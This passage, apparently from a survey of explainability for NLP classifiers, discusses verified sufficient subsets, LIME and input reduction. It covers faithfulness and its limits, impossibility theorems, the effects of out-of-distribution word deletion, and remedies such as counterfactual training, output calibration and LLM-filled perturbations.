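La Malfa and colleagues test for bias using the fact that adding words to a set that passes gives another set that passes. To find out whether names can affect a prediction, they check whether any set without the names passes. If none does, some permitted replacement of the names alone changes the prediction. They found that replacing names could change the predictions of small networks that classified reviews of *Austin Powers in Goldmember* and *Frida*.

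They also tested whether anchors hold for every permitted replacement. On film reviews, anchors for their simpler networks had an average precision of 0.996, but only 12.5% passed this test. For convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring words, the average precision was 0.995 and none passed. One counterexample among thousands of variations is enough to fail this stricter test, and it may be a point in the box that matches no real word, so these results do not show that Anchors fails at its own task.

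### Finding the smallest set

If nothing else is known about a black-box model, confirming that a sufficient subset is the smallest requires testing every subset with fewer words. For a four-word subset of a 200-word review, that means testing 1,333,500 sets of one, two or three words. Testing one set does not reveal whether a larger or smaller one is sufficient, as the example "not merely good" shows. Carter and colleagues therefore use an approximate search, as do Ribeiro and colleagues, who call finding the anchor with the largest coverage intractable.

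For verified explanations, a single pass through the words is enough to find a minimal set, one that passes the check and contains no smaller set that does. The procedure starts with all the words fixed and lets each one vary in turn. If the remaining fixed words still pass, that word stays free to vary. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* that this takes only one check per input, but that each check is NP-complete. No known method is fast for every network, and the time can grow exponentially with the network's size.

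A minimal set is not always the smallest one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the first input is enough alone, while the second and third are enough only together. A procedure that starts by releasing the first input ends with the other two, when one would have been enough. The order of the checks therefore matters, but choosing a good order requires knowing which inputs are important, which is what the explanation was supposed to show.

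### How far verification has scaled

La Malfa and colleagues verified explanations for texts of up to 100 words, on networks with at most 20,000 parameters, whereas BERT has more than 100 million. Even on these small networks, the running time was hard to predict. For the five-word text "this one is baaaaad movie!", one algorithm did not finish within two hours, while another took 0.79 seconds.

Since then, researchers have made progress mainly on images. Bassan and colleagues merge neurons that behave alike to get a smaller network that is faster to check. The merging ensures that any set that passes on the smaller network also passes on the original. This reduced the average time per image from 6.5 hours to 2.8 hours for traffic signs, and from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits. They also checked the sets from Anchors and from Carter and colleagues' method. At most 25% passed on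 any of the three image datasets, although neither method guarantees that its sets will pass such a test.

Larger networks also make it harder for a verifier to finish within its time limit, and the usual procedure keeps every input that the verifier could not decide on in time. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) explain how a network with about 230,000 simple non-linear units classified a handwritten digit. So many pixels were undecided that the explanation covered a large part of the image. They therefore separate the undecided pixels from those for which the verifier found a change that alters the prediction. The pixels with a known change were few and easy to interpret, but nobody knows whether the undecided ones matter.

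Boumazouza and colleagues compute bounds on how far the output can move instead of running exact checks, which lets them release many inputs at once. Two inputs that are irrelevant individually may matter together, as "funny" and "moving" do for EITHER, so the method bounds the combined effect of the inputs it releases. They report the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a type of deep image network, on small photographs. Because the bounds are cautious, the method may keep inputs that an exact check would release.

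### The advantage of a checkable claim

The claim that a few words alone are enough for a prediction is modest, but running the model once on those words can confirm it. Confirming that a word has a LIME weight of 0.3 takes more than one query, because the weight summarises thousands of outputs and depends on the bandwidth. A sufficient subset can also disprove a belief about a model. For example, when the question-answering model selects the same answer without the word "Broncos", this shows that it did not need that word.

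Sufficient subsets can also show differences that scores miss. In a long review, LIME with a very wide bandwidth gives "funny" and "moving" weights of 0.5 each, for EITHER as well as for BOTH, while input reduction returns one word for EITHER and two for BOTH. Camburu and colleagues make the same point about Shapley values, scores that average a word's effect over all subsets of the other words. They suggest using scores and subsets together, since scores can show that a word outside the subset still affects the model's output.

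Some evidence suggests that people benefit from knowing when an explanation applies. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students, all with some training in machine learning, to predict a model's answers to questions about a picture. The students could also answer "I don't know". The table shows the results for one of the two pictures.

| What the students had seen | Questions they answered | Correct answers among these |
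|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 39.8% | 61.5% |
| One LIME explanation | 71.5% | 57.5% |
| One anchor | 31.9% | 93.0% |

Multiplying the two columns shows that, across all questions, students with LIME predicted roughly 41% of the answers correctly and 30% wrongly. With an anchor, they predicted fewer correctly, roughly 30%, but made confident mistakes on only about 2%.

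## What faithfulness requires and what queries can show

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. LIME and input reduction show only how the model behaves, so drawing conclusions about that process from their results requires a further argument.

An explanation can be plausible, locally faithful or useful and still misrepresent how the model reached its prediction, so none of these properties should be mistaken for faithfulness to that process. Usefulness here means how much an explanation helps someone with a task, such as deciding when to accept a prediction.

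### A useful explanation made of random words

Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented system to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. The system highlights random content words when a classifier's prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept more of the correct predictions and reject more of the wrong ones than they would without the system. The highlights improve people's decisions even though they have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

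No real system would fit this pattern exactly, but any link between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will help users in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject users' performance as a measure of faithfulness. They also reject people's judgements of explanations, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model. The user studies of LIME therefore do not show whether it is faithful.

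Their example of the harm is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning, a convincing but false one may be worse than none.

### The argument from identical outputs

The main argument against reading the results of LIME and input reduction as faithful explanations has three premises:

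1. A faithful explanation represents the process that produced the prediction.
2. Leave-one-out, LIME and input reduction with exact scores depend only on the model's outputs for the original text and altered copies of it.
3. Two different processes can produce the same output for every possible text.

If two models work differently but give the same output for every text, these methods must give the same result for both. The result therefore can't show how the two processes differ.

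For example, either of two programs could implement model EITHER, which outputs 1 if a review contains "funny" or "moving" and 0 otherwise. FUNNY-FIRST looks for "funny". If it finds the word, it outputs 1 and stops. Otherwise it looks for "moving" and outputs 1 if it finds that word and 0 if it doesn't. MOVING-FIRST looks for the two words in the opposite order.

| Review | FUNNY-FIRST looks for | MOVING-FIRST looks for | Output of both |
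|---|---|---|---|
| funny moving film | funny | moving | 1 |
| funny film | funny | moving, then funny | 1 |
| moving film | funny, then moving | moving | 1 |
| film | funny, then moving | moving, then funny | 0 |

On the full review, each program finds a different word and never looks for the other. A query shows only the last column, which is the same for both, so the earlier results for EITHER hold for both programs, including the three zeros from leave-one-out and the equal LIME weights for "funny" and "moving". If input reduction breaks ties by deleting the earliest word, it returns "moving" for both, although FUNNY-FIRST never looked for "moving" in the full review.

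Neural networks can also solve the same task in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied networks trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. Small changes to the settings and starting values led networks to learn different algorithms from the same training data, and some networks ran several algorithms in parallel. Two networks could therefore answer every sum correctly but compute the answers differently. Their exact probabilities might differ enough for an investigator to tell them apart with queries, but the investigator would first have to know what each algorithm's probabilities look like.

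*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models of natural phenomena. A model can reproduce all of a phenomenon's inputs and outputs without sharing its structure, so even a faithful explanation of the model may not describe the phenomenon.

### Whether gradients escape the argument

The second premise still applies to the method of Feng and colleagues, although they scored words with gradients computed inside the network. A gradient measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, so two models with the same outputs on every input, including all the points between words, also have the same gradients.

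The two programs have smooth counterparts that show this. Let a be 1 if "funny" is present and 0 if it is absent, let b do the same for "moving", and allow values in between. FUNNY-FIRST becomes

a + b · (1 − a)

so that b counts only to the extent that a is missing. MOVING-FIRST becomes b + a · (1 − b). Both expressions equal a + b − ab. The gradient is therefore 1 − b for "funny" and 1 − a for "moving" in both, and for the full review it is 0 for each word.

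Two networks can agree on every real text but differ at points between the words' embeddings, and then their gradients may differ too. The difference can be large enough to change the result of gradient-based input reduction, which selected different words for Wang and colleagues' models even though the models made nearly identical predictions. Such a difference shows how each network responds to inputs that no text produces, but not which words the network used.

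To tell the programs apart, an investigator has to examine the steps between input and output or interfere with them. If an engineer disables the second check in each program and enters "funny film", FUNNY-FIRST still outputs 1, but MOVING-FIRST outputs 0. The order of the checks therefore matters to someone who plans to edit the programs, though not to someone who only wants to know what the unaltered programs will output.

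Researchers can interfere with a neural network in a similar way through interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, replace some of its internal values with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy, which Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes as a graded measure of faithfulness. Computing it requires access to the network's internal values, which a black-box model doesn't provide.

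### What LIME claims, and what counts as a process

The argument is against a stronger claim than Ribeiro and colleagues make for LIME. They write that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, and they ask only that it match how the model behaves near the text. By that standard, FUNNY-FIRST and MOVING-FIRST should get the same explanation because they behave in the same way.

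The modest claim can also be defended as a claim about the process, if the process is described coarsely enough. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) illustrates levels of description with bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. A correct description can include every comparison, only the list after each pass, or, at the coarsest level, only the unsorted and sorted lists. At the coarsest level, the two programs for EITHER are the same process, which turns a review into a 1 or a 0.

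According to *Causal Abstraction*, LIME works at the level of inputs and outputs. Changing a model's input is an intervention, so LIME measures cause and effect, but only between the input and the output. The paper concludes that LIME reveals nothing meaningful about the causal structure in between.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls a tool inherently faithful if running the model can show directly whether the tool's central claim is true, even if the claim doesn't fully explain the mechanism. The claim "The model still predicts 'positive' when it receives only the word 'funny'" meets this standard. A claim based on LIME's weights may not, because the weights describe the surrogate rather than the model itself. The paper acknowledges that claims that meet the standard can be less informative than those of other methods, and it uses those other methods to suggest claims to test.

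Behaviour places some limits on what the process can be. If a model with no randomness gives different outputs for a text with and without "Host", some step must have responded to the difference between the two texts. This was enough to discredit the newsgroups classifier, whatever its calculation looked like. But an unchanged output doesn't show that the model ignored the deleted word. Deleting "funny" from the full review leaves FUNNY-FIRST's output at 1, although "funny" is the only word the program had searched for and found.

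### Three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

Researchers can't see a model's reasoning process, so they have to test indirectly whether an explanation is faithful to it. Jacovi and Goldberg found that these tests rest on three assumptions, which they describe without endorsing.

**The model assumption** is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This contradicts the third premise above. It implies that a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently although they make the same predictions. But a method that correctly reported "funny" for FUNNY-FIRST and "moving" for MOVING-FIRST would fail this test, while LIME would pass it by reporting the same weights for both programs. The assumption also implies that a surrogate is unfaithful if it makes different decisions from the model it explains. This is more defensible as a way to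 reject a surrogate, but a surrogate that matches every decision may still reach those decisions by different steps.

Under the **prediction assumption**, a model makes similar decisions on two similar texts if and only if its reasoning is similar. Studies rely on this assumption when they edit a text slightly and count changes in the explanation as errors. FUNNY-FIRST is a counterexample because it outputs 1 for both "funny film" and "moving film" but needs one check for the first and two for the second. Similar reasoning can also lead to different decisions. If an edit lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.51 to 0.49, the decision changes although the calculation may be almost the same.

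**The linearity assumption** is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. If it holds, a score for each word can be a faithful explanation, and researchers can test the scores by deleting the highest-scoring words and seeing how the prediction changes. EITHER and BOTH violate the assumption because the effect of deleting "funny" depends on whether "moving" is present. Jacovi and Goldberg note that other researchers have criticised this assumption with good reason.

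A failed test can therefore mean that the explanation is unfaithful or that the assumption doesn't hold for the model. Finding out which requires knowing more about how the model works, but *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the true reasoning process of a complex model is typically unknown.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to ask whether a method is strictly faithful. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes and so loses information, which means researchers will always be able to find inputs where the explanation doesn't match the process. They propose judging faithfulness by degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some groups of similar texts but not for others.

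Grading requires a scale. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define one in terms of interventions, such as removing words from the input. Their definition requires the scores to predict the effect of each intervention to within a tolerance ξ:

|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

It also requires that training prepared the model for the altered inputs, and deleting words often breaks this condition. The table applies only the first requirement to EITHER and the review "funny moving film". The predicted fall is the sum of the deleted words' scores, and the LIME weights use the default bandwidth.

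| Words deleted | Actual fall in output | Fall predicted by leave-one-out | Fall predicted by LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| funny | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| funny and moving | 1 | 0 | 0.82 |

Leave-one-out is exact for single deletions, but when both "funny" and "moving" are deleted it is off by 1, while LIME is off by only 0.18. Which is more faithful depends on which deletions we count. *Causal Abstraction* treats this as one of three choices involved in defining a graded measure, along with how to compare outputs and how to combine the results into one number. It argues that the right choices depend on the use, since an explanation used for safety may need to be perfect for some inputs but not for others. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes measures of faithfulness in a similar way and shows that they can rank the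 same explanations differently.

A grade is thus informative only if its author says what it measures. Grading also does not answer the argument from identical outputs. FUNNY-FIRST and MOVING-FIRST have the same actual falls in the table, so any grade computed from those falls will be the same for both.

### Models designed to be readable

Rudin would avoid the problem by not using black boxes for important decisions. If an explanation model agrees with a black box on 90% of cases, she argues, it is wrong about the other 10%, and users can't tell whether their own case is among them. Even near-perfect agreement would not show that the explanation is faithful, because the explanation model may reach the same outputs from different features.

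Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal history without using race, since both are correlated with race in the data. She suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

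LIME for text is less prone to this mistake. ProPublica's model came from data about real people, in which race and criminal history are correlated. LIME deletes words at random, so even if "moving" appeared in every real review that contained "funny", many of LIME's copies would contain one without the other. If the model used only "funny", then "moving" would get a weight near zero in a long review. Random deletion still can't distinguish the two programs for EITHER, because their outputs agree on every copy.

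A readable model would settle that question, since anyone who can see FUNNY-FIRST's code knows which word it checks first. Rudin reports that a list of three rules based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarises her proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. That would probably rule out most black boxes for such decisions.

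Jacovi and Goldberg would hold such models to the same tests as any other explanation. That is easy for three printed rules but much harder for a language model, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues' own attempt shows. They work at Guide Labs, which trains language models to be interpretable. Their model, Steerling-8B, has a layer just before the output that represents the text as a set of labelled concepts. The contributions of these concepts and a remainder add up exactly to the score for each possible output token.

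They list five conditions for calling such a model inherently interpretable. The concepts must be part of the actual computation, their scores must predict the effects of interventions, and training must have prepared the model for those interventions. The concepts' labels must also be accurate, and together the concepts must account for a large enough share of the output. A model can meet the conditions about computation and fail the one about labels. In their example, a concept labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. The score correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the concept, but a reader who trusts the label will misunderstand why.

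The company reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. This suggests that a model can be made readable without a severe loss of performance, although the figures are the company's own. Only part of the model is readable, however. An ordinary transformer still turns the words into concepts, and the company doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model.

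### The impossibility theorems

Several theorems show that attributions can fail even at describing behaviour, which is all that the modest reading asks of them. The best known is by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider someone who looks at a feature's score and tries to infer how the model would respond to a change in that feature, for example whether raising a loan applicant's income would raise the chance of approval. For a large class of methods, they prove that this person cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing. The theorem has these conditions:

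- The method is complete, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output on a set of baseline inputs.
- The method is also linear. If the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The feature can take a continuous range of values around its current one, and some baseline inputs lie outside the range that the user is asking about.
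- The possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. The proof is easiest to follow with a single feature, where completeness makes the score equal to the output at the current value minus the average output over the baseline. Suppose one model's output rises near the current value and another's falls. Changing each model's outputs far from that value can shift its average until both models get the same score, such as 0. The user then can't tell from the score which model's output rises and which one's falls.

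LIME for text does not meet these conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues list LIME among the methods that are not complete and linear. Completeness fails for the earlier rule that requires ten particular words, because LIME's ten weights of about 0.045 add up to only 0.45, although deleting all the words lowers the output from 1 to 0. They also expect their proof to extend only to features with more than a few values, and a word in LIME has only two, present or absent.

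LIME can be unreliable even though the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested a version of LIME for numerical inputs on small networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. It did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but every method they tested was close to guessing on the images.

The "no free lunch" theorem in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) has far weaker conditions, and LIME does meet them. It applies to any simple model fitted to a black box around one input. If no simple model can match the black box everywhere, then one that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in another. Its largest error there is at least as large as the best simple model's largest error over all inputs.

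For EITHER, the best weighted sum is 0.25 plus 0.5 for each of "funny" and "moving" that is present, which is off by 0.25 on every copy. A surrogate fitted only to the full review and its single deletions matches EITHER exactly on those texts. But it outputs 1 whichever words are deleted, so it is off by 1 when both are missing. The theorem implies that good local fidelity can't be extended to all other texts, but not that LIME fails near the original text.

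Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation adds to what someone already knows. They start with all the models that would make the observed prediction and keep those that would also get the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one, where complexity is measured by how well the models in a set can fit random labels. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is accurate but uninformative, because it rules out no further models.

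A model's gradient is informative if the model is known to be linear, because the gradient and the prediction together determine the whole model. But if the model could be any differentiable function, the gradient is uninformative, since changing the function only in a tiny region around the input can produce any gradient there. Anchors are also uninformative for decision trees in general, but informative for trees known to be shallow. Günther and colleagues conclude that developers should disclose how simple or robust a model is, or guarantee that an explanation also holds for nearby inputs.

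Their theorems are about tables of numbers, and they treat LIME as an approximate gradient. That describes LIME poorly for text, where the average copy it makes is missing half the words. A similar limit still applies, because LIME's weights depend only on the model's outputs for copies of one text. Without other assumptions about the model, we can't use those weights to learn anything about its output for a review with different words.

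*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on equally good models depending on different features, so it is more relevant to whether explanations stay the same after retraining than to whether LIME correctly describes one fixed model.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question about a model's behaviour and answering it with direct queries. One such question is whether small changes to ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, can noticeably change the model's output. If the output can't change too abruptly, roughly 20,000 queries will detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and never report one that isn't there. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For text, someone can find out whether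 deleting any combination of ten particular words would change a prediction by trying all 1,024 combinations. The answer is certain for that text and those deletions, and it requires no surrogate or assumption about how the model reasons.

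## Deleted words and texts the model was never trained on

LIME and input reduction explain a model's response to a normal text using its responses to versions with words deleted. Ten words in a review can be kept or deleted in 1,024 combinations, and most of the resulting texts are not proper sentences. A model trained on complete reviews has probably seen nothing like these texts, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. Leave-one-out deletes only one word at a time, but LIME deletes half of the words on average, and input reduction may leave only one.

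Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured in *Double Trouble* how much such damage lowers the accuracy of BERT classifiers. The table gives the drop in percentage points.

| Change to the text | Film reviews | Inference between sentences | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One token replaced with a word that BERT suggests | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Many tokens deleted, as in LIME | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

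Deleting a single word hardly affects the model's results, but LIME's deletions affect them a lot. A person would also do worse with half the words missing, because some of the evidence is gone. The drops in the last row therefore reflect both the loss of information and the model's reaction to broken text.

### Outputs that training does not determine

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that explanations based on such inputs reflect something other than what readers expect. Training fits a network's outputs to the training texts but does little to determine its outputs for texts unlike those. These outputs depend partly on the random starting weights, the order of the training examples, and design choices such as how strongly training penalised large weights. Explanations calculated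 from them therefore depend on these things too.

Readers don't expect this. When told that a word was important to a prediction, they will assume the model learned from its training data to treat the word as evidence. Hase and colleagues call this mismatch "social misalignment", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

Their example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative from a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction, an investigator replaces the word with MASK, a placeholder token that never appears in the dictionary. Each text has only one word, so the altered text is always just MASK, and the word's score is

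f(y | word) − f(y | MASK)

The dictionary doesn't determine the second term, the model's output for MASK. Suppose that two copies of this model, trained from different random starting weights, both give "superb" a probability of 0.98 for "positive" and "decent" a probability of 0.80. If the first copy outputs 0.50 for MASK, the words' scores are 0.48 and 0.30. If the second outputs 0.90, the scores are 0.08 and −0.10. "Decent" then counts for "positive" in one copy and against it in the other, although both copies give it the same probability.

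The difference between the two words is 0.18 in both copies, so their ranking doesn't change. The same can happen in longer texts. If each missing word lowers a model's confidence by an extra 0.005 just because the text becomes odder, every leave-one-out score rises by 0.005, and so does every weight in LIME's fit to the full set of words. The ranking changes only if the extra effect depends on which word is missing, for instance because deleting "is" makes a sentence ungrammatical and deleting "very" does not.

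Hase and colleagues leave it to future work to determine how much random starting weights influence explanations in practice. Their influence seems limited in some cases, since a second network usually made the same predictions as the first on Feng and colleagues' reduced SNLI inputs.

### The deletion did change the output

Hase and colleagues themselves state the strongest objection to such worries. Hooker and colleagues had argued that nobody can tell whether a model does worse on damaged texts because information is missing or because the texts are unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues reply that, for one trained model, there is no doubt about the cause, since the investigator changed only the words and the output changed. They add that a different model, trained on damaged texts, might have responded differently.

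The objection is correct about behaviour. The question-answering model did keep its answer without the word "Broncos", whatever texts it had learned from. Someone who wants to know how a deployed model will handle garbled or shortened messages needs this kind of information.

It does not justify the usual interpretation, though. If deleting a word lowers the model's output by 0.3, the drop is real, but it may not measure how much weight the model learned to give that word as evidence. Retraining the model from several random starting points would help separate what it learned from the data from other effects of the deletion, since learned effects should reappear each time. Retraining isn't possible for someone who can only query a finished model.

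The argument also depends on what the reader has been led to expect. A reader told only that deleting "moving" lowers the confidence by 0.3 hasn't been misled, but can't conclude much about how the model uses "moving" in complete sentences, which is usually what people want to know.

### Blanks, gaps and likely words

One possible remedy is to remove words in a way that disturbs the model less. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. A sentiment model classified "It's also, clearly, great fun." as positive with a probability of 0.979. When they replaced the comma after "clearly" with an empty padding token, the probability fell to 0.890. So the comma gets a score of 0.089, although it contains no information about the film.

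Kim and colleagues instead average the model's output over the words that could plausibly stand in that place:

f(y | x without word i) ≈ Σ p(w | the other words) · f(y | x with w in place of word i)

The sum runs over candidate words w, and p is the probability that BERT assigns to each candidate given the rest of the sentence. Replacing the comma with "a" leaves the model's output at 0.977. Replacing it with "not" lowers the output to 0.457, but BERT assigns "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it barely affects the average. In 500 film reviews, words that people had marked as neutral got an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with padding tokens.

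The method needs one query per candidate. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so Kim and colleagues ignored candidates with a probability below 1 in 100,000. Pham and colleagues got similar results with only the ten most likely words, which still requires ten queries for each word of the text.

Averaging has a more serious flaw. If BERT gives the original word a probability of p, the fall in the output is

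(1 − p) · (f(y | x) − average output with the other candidates)

This fall can never be larger than 1 − p, where p is the probability BERT gives to the original word. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, so the fall can't exceed 0.0003, however strongly the classifier depends on "hot". Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's last layer with random numbers three times, and the score of "hot" stayed near zero each time. Words that BERT can guess are common. It guessed the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset.

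A score near zero correctly measures what "hot" adds to what the other words already imply, but it misleads someone who wants to know whether the classifier uses the word. Pham and colleagues found no evidence that averaging over BERT's replacements explains classifiers better than deleting the word. Kim and colleagues had reported an advantage for averaging, but their test also used BERT to replace words, which favoured their method.

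Realistic replacements may help LIME more, since it removes many words at once. Pham and colleagues filled each gap in LIME's copies with the word BERT predicted as most likely. The resulting explanations were slightly but consistently better at finding words whose removal made a retrained classifier perform worse, and slightly worse at matching the words that people had highlighted. Filling gaps can also put a deleted word back, so the surrogate may learn from a copy that is recorded as lacking "hot" but still contains it.

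Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words:

- deleting them, so that the text becomes shorter
- replacing them with the MASK token
- replacing the numbers that represent them with zeros
- setting the network's attention to skip them while all other words keep their positions
- averaging over likely replacements, as Kim and colleagues do

They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random from film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs, and checked how often BERT and RoBERTa still gave the right label. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the removed words with MASK tokens or made the model's attention skip them. The largest accuracy gap between these two methods and the third-best ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 points, depending on the model and dataset. Using zeros instead lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews by up to 10.5 points more than MASK tokens did.

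Averaging was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method, though the comparison put it at a disadvantage. Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over ten random removals per text for the other four methods, but used only one removal for averaging because it was so slow. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar a text is to a model. A natural replacement such as "not" adds real evidence for the other label, so a changed prediction may be justified.

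Switching between these methods takes little effort, but skipping a word in the attention step or setting its numbers to zero requires access to the network. With a black-box model, anyone can still delete words from a text before sending it.

### Teaching the model to read fragments

A more thorough remedy is to train the model on reduced texts as well, which Hase and colleagues call counterfactual training. For every text in a training batch, they added a reduced copy with the same label. Each copy kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words.

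In the dictionary example, a model trained this way would receive MASK as input many times, labelled positive about as often as the words in the dictionary are. Its output for MASK would approach the share of positive words, and a word's score would measure how much the word changes the prediction from that share. Feng and colleagues' entropy training rewarded uncertainty on all the reduced texts it used, whereas counterfactual training lets a model make a confident prediction on a fragment such as "masterpiece" if the data support it. When a fragment contains no evidence, the model learns to predict the overall frequencies of the labels.

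The extra training raised BERT's accuracy on reduced SNLI texts by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between the ways of removing words that Hase and colleagues tested with it. On complete texts, it lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, with results ranging from a gain of 0.06 points to a loss of 1.46.

In a test relevant to input reduction, Hase and colleagues also searched at random for small sets of words on which a model stays confident. On SNLI, ordinary BERT models were on average 1.5 points more confident on the best sets than on the full text, while models trained on reduced texts were 15.4 points less confident. Fragments that preserve an SNLI prediction were therefore easy to find partly because the ordinary models had not been trained on fragments. The difference was much smaller on the other datasets.

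Only someone who can train the model can use this remedy, and it doubles the number of texts in each batch. The objection that Hase and colleagues raised against Hooker also applies, because a model trained on fragments is a different model and its explanations do not describe the one it replaces. A developer can avoid this problem by deploying the new model, but even then Hase and colleagues can't guarantee that random starting weights no longer influence the explanations.

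*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) argues for a stricter position, that scores based on removing words are valid only for models that have had this kind of training, which it calls masked fine-tuning. It also checks after every round of masking that the altered text still resembles the model's training data.

### Correcting the outputs afterwards

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, try to get some of the same benefit without retraining. They study cases where removing parts of an input pushes a model towards a particular label. For example, an image classifier that recognised a brain tumour switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour was still visible.

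Their method, MCal, leaves the model as it is and corrects its outputs on altered inputs:

corrected scores = W · z + b

Here z is the list of the model's raw scores for the labels, before they are converted to probabilities, and W and b contain the numbers that MCal learns, only six in total for two labels. MCal fits them so that the corrected prediction for an altered input matches the model's own prediction for the original as often as possible. Since the skew depends on how much is missing, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share of removed words.

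After the correction, LIME was better at finding the regions of brain scans that preserve the model's confidence. In tests of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions, separate corrections reduced the skew more than a single correction did.

MCal takes little compute and works on a black-box model if the model returns its raw scores. But it uses only those scores, so it has to correct two altered texts in the same way whenever the model gives them the same scores. It can correct a general bias towards "healthy" or "positive", but not an unusual reaction to the deletion of one particular word. As with retraining, the explanation describes the changed model rather than the original.

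Sridhar and colleagues also warn that someone can build a model that uses attributes such as race or gender but looks harmless in such explanations.

### Fluent rewrites by a language model

Two recent versions of LIME use a large language model to write complete sentences in place of LIME's broken copies. Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025), in *LLiMe*, let the language model use words that aren't in the original text and make sure that the new sentences cover all the labels. LIME can't guarantee this, because deleting words from a strongly positive review may never produce a negative prediction. Besides weights, LLiMe reports the edits that change the prediction most.

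In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object that free paraphrasing changes word choice, grammar and tone at once, so the surrogate can't separate their effects. Their method first chooses which words to remove, then prompts a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fill the gaps without changing any other words. It makes 20 copies of each text. The language model is meant to fill the gaps so that the predicted label stays the same in half the copies and changes in the rest.

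Mihaila and colleagues report that LIME-LLM improves on LIME's ROC-AUC by 34% to 135%. ROC-AUC here is the probability that a word people marked as a reason for the label gets a higher score than a word they did not mark, so random scores give 0.5. The measure therefore tests plausibility, although they also describe the result as greater faithfulness. In the newsgroups example, a method that correctly reported the classifier's use of "Host" would have scored lower for doing so.

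The last row of the table is LIME's ranking turned upside down, which changes a score of s to 1 − s.

| Method | Film reviews | Toxic posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| LIME, ranking reversed | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.745 |

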